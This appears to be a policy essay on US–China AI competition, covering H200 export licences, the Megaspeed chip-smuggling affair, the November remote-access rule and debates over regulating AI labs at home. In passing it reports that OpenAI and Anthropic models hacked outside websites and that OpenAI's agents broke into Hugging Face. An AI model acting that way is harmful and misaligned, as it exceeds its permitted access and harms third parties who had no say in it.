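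The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

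An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the approved chips would at least match everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Delivering all of them could have roughly doubled China's supply of new chips. But Nvidia called its shipments "limited", and in November it said they had stopped, so the programme probably added far less.

### The Nvidia affair

Huang resigned in November 2026 at the request of Nvidia's board, amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. Press reports described the executive as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Huang told Congress in prepared remarks that he had not believed this and did not think he had ever passed on confidential information. The board took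 him back after 11 days and said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government".

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how Megaspeed got its chips, drawing largely on reporting by the *New York Times*. In October 2023 BIS blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a holding company belonging to the Megaspeed executive transferred ownership to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Sellers needed no export licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean.

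Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suggests that Aivres may have been one of them. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not forbid sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

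On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips into China. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting any, and that he could not answer for where his customers resold them. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. McGuire thinks the hearings revealed at least a massive compliance failure, and leaves it to investigators to determine what Nvidia knew.

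*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written with colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Part of the evidence is public trade data. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Taiwan records where a shipment goes next, while China records where the goods were made, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

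The mismatch alone does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price they say only AI servers reach, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They put the value of these servers at $11 billion or more for the year. Licensed H200 servers could account for some of the rise, if they took the same route. The prices are good reason to think that large numbers of AI chips reached China, but they don't show which models were sold or who sold them. The 1.5 gigawatt figure also rests on private data.

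The affair also reflects badly on the Commerce Department, if the reports are right. Rhodium Group relays claims that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia on 23 November.

### Renting instead of buying

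A Chinese lab can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without smuggling them. This was generally legal until November 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Washington had chosen to allow it for good reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prohibited most of it with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Although BIS issued the rule, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

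The rule restricts rentals indirectly, by controlling the delivery of chips to data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million on the bureau's scale of processing power, or roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar processing power, so the limit is low enough to stop a serious training run. Operators must add together the processing power of sites that work as one. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

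The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. This should catch future cases like Megaspeed, because a Singapore address no longer removes the need for a licence. For other countries, much still depends on what the exporter knows, and Huang says in his defence that he did not know.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. This would strengthen the policy's legal basis, since Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. Mueller sees this development as a warning that controls on compute cannot work without covering more and more of the digital economy. He is right that the controls are expanding, as they have spread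 since 2022 from chips to memory and now to cloud services. Whether that expansion is justified depends on how much the controls slow China down.

### Are the present restrictions enough?

Asked about older chips such as the H200, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had curtailed remote access. His department had just written the remote-access rule, so he had some reason to think the restrictions were sufficient. But Nvidia chose to stop shipping H200s even though it had approvals, and the January rule that allows the sales remains in force. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

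*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published three days after Bessent's interview, calls for legislators to step in. It argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". "Knowingly" is a strong word a week after the administration closed the largest loophole. It better describes the American data centres and the sales to Aivres, and it would also describe the Megaspeed case if Commerce did stall the investigation.

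McGuire expects Congress to pass three bills by the end of the year, including the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China in place for at least 18 months. Putting the ban into law would stop a president from trading it away in talks with Beijing. By McGuire's description, though, the AI Overwatch Act would not restrict the H200, the chip that BIS has been licensing.

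AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (3 December 2026) argues that the scandal has hurt China most, and that what matters most to Chinese technology companies is whether Huang's support for their ambitions returns with him. Events since his resignation suggest that they have already lost a good deal. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI servers bound for four South-East Asian countries, banks have put loans for related projects on hold, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Huang can lobby for looser rules again, but he cannot easily bring back lenders and suppliers who now see China as a legal risk.

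### Fedasiuk's "Tech West"

Fedasiuk wants to sell chips almost everywhere outside China. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026), published a month before the scandal, Fedasiuk called America the world's supplier of advanced compute and wrote, "We should export it—just not to China." This approach keeps some of Huang's case, since developers in other countries would keep using CUDA and Nvidia would keep earning money for research. It drops the part about China that Scissors attacks.

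The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to sell chips widely abroad while keeping Chinese companies from using them. South-East Asia is an obvious market for American compute, but it is also where Chinese companies went to rent the chips they could not buy. The more widely Nvidia sells, the more middlemen BIS has to watch. Checking a buyer's nationality offers little protection when a Chinese-controlled firm can register in Singapore within weeks, so a ban on sales to China has to include checks on who uses the chips after delivery as well as who orders them.

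The November rule's exception for American companies is one way to do this. If they own the data centres, Washington can inspect the sites and punish violations under its own laws, and foreign customers still get the computing power. Some governments will dislike this because they want AI infrastructure that Washington cannot switch off. They have few alternatives for now, as Huawei cannot make enough good chips even for China. That gives BIS time to license these exports carefully without losing the market to Huawei.

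## Would regulating AI at home hand the lead to China?

Several AEI writers who want to keep American chips away from China also want Washington to regulate American AI companies lightly. They think heavy regulation would slow those companies down and give Chinese labs time to catch up, which the chip controls are meant to prevent.

Klon Kitchen, a nonresident senior fellow at AEI, made this argument about Europe in *America Must Lead the AI Revolution* (2025). He counted the European Union's AI Act among the "monstrosities" of European regulation and warned against letting adversaries set the pace of AI development. Pethokoukis, in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (May 2025), opposed any policy amounting to a "preemptive pause" of unknown length. He wanted federal pre-emption, meaning one national law that overrides state laws, and preferred rules for particular problems,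 such as fraud, to limits on how companies train models. Michael Strain, who holds a chair in political economy at AEI, objected to state regulation in *Trump Is Correct*. He supported President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which moved against state AI laws and promised a national framework to help the country win the AI race.

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign a different order, on AI safety. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. The thought experiment explains why a lead is worth having, but a case against any particular rule needs four premises: the rule slows American developers, the delay is large compared with their lead, Chinese developers face no similar burden, and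 the lead matters for American security.

### How much of the lead would a rule use up?

Trump cancelled the May order hours before the signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, it lets developers volunteer powerful new models for government testing 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. A lab can keep training its next model during the wait, and the government sees the finished one before the public does, so the wait mainly delays sales.

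The cost of state laws is harder to measure. Complying with dozens of rulebooks takes money and lawyers, which small companies can least afford. That is a reason to have one set of rules, but a strict national law would end the patchwork as surely as a lenient one. Congress has been reluctant to override state laws without replacing them. The Senate struck a moratorium on them from the 2025 budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill also failed, as CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* recounts. Conservatives are divided too. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* calls for federal standards first, on the grounds that Americans won't adopt systems they have no reason to trust. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, a Reminder*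 is by someone who is ordinarily "a stout defender" of decentralised government but admits to having started in the "mushy middle" on pre-emption.

Accidents slow developers down as well. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A rule that prevented some of those failures might cause little delay overall, though nobody has shown that any proposed rule would have prevented them.

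Most recent estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, reports congressional testimony that China was about seven months behind in April, close to the eight months that official American testers found for DeepSeek's best model that month. Rosen also cites a Stanford finding that Anthropic's top model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 per cent, but that is a difference in scores, which can't easily be converted into months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap lower, at two to three months, down from 12 to 14.

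If the lead is seven months and every American model waits 30 days for testing, the lead in released models drops to six months and stays there, because each later model also comes out one month late. A 90-day wait would cut it to four months. A rule that slowed research itself would keep shrinking the lead. If American labs progressed 10 per cent more slowly and Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would fall by about 1.2 months a year and disappear in just under six years. A complete pause would eliminate the lead in seven months, unless China paused as well.

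The China argument is therefore strong against the open-ended pause that Pethokoukis opposed in 2025 but weak against a month of testing. The 90-day version is harder to judge, because it would leave the US a comfortable lead by most estimates but none by Asia Society's.

### China's own rules

Chinese developers already work under heavier regulation than anything in Trump's order. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, counts more than half a dozen binding national rules on AI. Beijing began with recommendation algorithms in 2021 and then restricted deepfakes. Its most important rule, from 2023, covers generative AI that the public can use. A company must register its model and, before release, ask it thousands of questions on subjects such as subversion of state power and age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, and the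 company must screen its training data in a similar way. Beijing has since required labels on AI-generated content and turned to psychological harm and job losses.

Some companies waited several months for approval. Others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. Yet Chinese models went from far behind American ones when the rule took effect in mid-2023 to competing with them within two years. Sheehan does not credit the rules for this. In Sheehan's view, money, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation, and the burden also eased as officials learned how the technology worked. Beijing issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write.

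This is good evidence against the premise that China bears no similar burden, but weaker evidence that America could regulate without losing ground. China was behind, so its labs could copy, partly through distillation, methods that the leader had to discover. Nobody knows whether they would have caught up sooner without the delays. China's rules also mostly govern what a model may tell the public, which may have little to do with how capable it is.

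An AEI commentary from April gives some support to that last point. *Our AI Race with China: The Good News* (Rosen, 2026) relays an essay in which the AI researcher Cameron Berg describes how a European team removed the censorship from a DeepSeek model. The model then answered freely on every subject Beijing had tried to suppress. This kind of censorship seems to be a layer on top of the model's abilities, so we can learn little from it about the effect of a law that limited training.

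Rosen draws the more hopeful lesson that chatbots may loosen the Communist Party's grip on information. Berg thinks uncensored American models would do this even better inside China. But getting them there would be difficult, since a model that answered every question freely would fail the 90 per cent test.

### What is the lead for?

Cybersecurity is the best reason to care about a lead of a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was too destabilising for cybersecurity to release publicly. If China is seven months from building an equivalent, American companies have about seven months to repair the flaws that Mythos finds, though the delay helps them only if someone makes the repairs. The announcement also changed minds in an administration that had opposed restrictions on AI labs because of competition with China. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for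 AI Governance?* describes officials starting to say afterwards that some regulation might be prudent.

Critics of the race framing doubt there is a finish line. Asia Society argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would keep changing and that rivals would copy it, as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) questions whether the best model is the right thing to measure. China uses smaller AI systems in production, and the essay suggests that spreading AI through the physical economy could eventually matter more than having the most advanced chatbot. If so, Americans should worry less about a month's delay at the frontier and more about whether their businesses use AI at all, a concern close to Heritage's about trust.

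Other critics look at who benefits from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology and defence companies invoked China while seeking a larger military role for AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) adds that talk of a race helps companies escape regulation and, they hope, win bailouts and energy subsidies. Lawfare quotes a trade-group leader who called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state rules "important in the race against China".

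This argument is self-interested, but the cyber example suggests that it is partly true. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the labs cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, but the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. A rule that bound all the American labs equally would relieve that pressure without giving any of them an advantage over the rest.

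### Hal Brands's case for slowing down

Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he did not know whether Washington could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, because China might carry on. Hal Brands, an AEI senior fellow and Johns Hopkins University professor, addresses that problem in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). The commentary appeared on 16 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their models had hacked outside websites. The heads of both companies were by then calling for "pacing", which Parrack defines as deliberately running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that labs devote to it, while continuing to put AI to use.

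Brands thinks the United States has room to slow down, but that if Washington is considering a pause or a slower pace, it must also get serious about making China show the same restraint. A year earlier, in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, Brands (2025) called America's lead perilous because Trump was gutting policies that might hold Beijing back, and noted that even Chinese companies admitted export controls had slowed them.

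Beijing would need a reason to agree to an AI deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will never sign one that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both sides. Chip controls are an obvious way to do this. But the threat is only useful in bargaining if the president can also withdraw it, and the AI Overwatch Act would make that harder. Congress would therefore find it hard to stop presidents from bargaining with the controls and still use them to win Chinese restraint.

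China Books Review's *Before parity* is more pessimistic about timing. It draws on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that Beijing won't discuss limits credibly until its AI is comparable to America's. The lead that lets the United States slow down safely may therefore also keep China from negotiating seriously. For now, the essay proposes a smaller step. When a new model passes an agreed threshold above the current state of the art, the country that developed it would give others time to strengthen their defences, and Beijing would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. China could easily make that promise while it is behind because it wouldn't yet have to act on it, but for the same reason the promise would be hard to rely on.

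A cap on research compute would also have little effect unless each side could verify how many chips the other has and what they are used for. The US government cannot estimate to within several hundred thousand how many Nvidia chips smugglers have taken into China. Tests of released models are easier to arrange, but they would miss models that a lab uses only internally.

Pacing might work to some extent without a treaty. *America First* raises the possibility that if Chinese labs advance mainly by copying American models, slowing AI development in America would also slow it in China. Moonshot's own advances suggest that the effect would be only partial.

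Official talks have a more modest goal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of a protocol with China to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", something both governments already want. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise think that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. In 2025, Pethokoukis called for early talks in the same newsletter in which he opposed a pause.

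### Free markets and export controls

Strict controls abroad and light rules at home can look odd together to people who distrust government. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, written for AEI, Mark Jamison (2026) reconciles them in the usual way, by accepting export restrictions for adversarial governments and clear military uses while wanting American AI to go to everyone else. He warns that such restrictions work for a while and then leave behind permanent foreign competitors. Kitchen similarly asked for controls that target adversaries without obstructing trusted partners.

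Economists have a respectable reason for such an exception. When Nvidia sells a chip that helps the Chinese military, neither buyer nor seller pays for the harm to American security, so the price doesn't include it. The same reasoning applies at home. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the harm fell on people who had no part in OpenAI's decisions. Anyone who accepts the exception for chips needs another reason to reject it for dangerous models.

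Rosen's "good news" commentary in effect extends it by commending one witness who told Congress that the chip ban needed rigorous enforcement, and another who asked for security standards for frontier labs and funding for the government's AI testers. Security standards are domestic regulation. A free-market scholar can support them and the chip controls while opposing, say, a state law on AI in hiring, because only the first two protect national security.

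The cost to companies is a poor reason to oppose all AI rules at home while supporting export controls. The controls helped push Nvidia out of a market it had dominated, while the June order asks labs to give a month voluntarily. Doubts about officials' competence don't settle the question either, because they apply to the controls too. BIS has repeatedly had to rewrite its chip rules after missing something important.

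If the controls work, they also weaken the case for light regulation. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, which would still leave time for safety work.

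Export controls account for only part of the nine-to-one advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites a gap in spending. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Parrack's calculation assumes that American labs would accept a cap on research and that China could not make up the difference with better methods.

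Even so, it is awkward to argue both that chip controls secure a large lead and that modest safety rules would lose it. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) avoid this problem by reversing the usual positions on both policies. They think export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading and that Washington would do better to regulate it at home.

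Parrack would keep the compute lead and use some of it to make the labs harder to steal from. American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government, and a spy who copied a model's trained parameters could immediately erase a seven-month lead.
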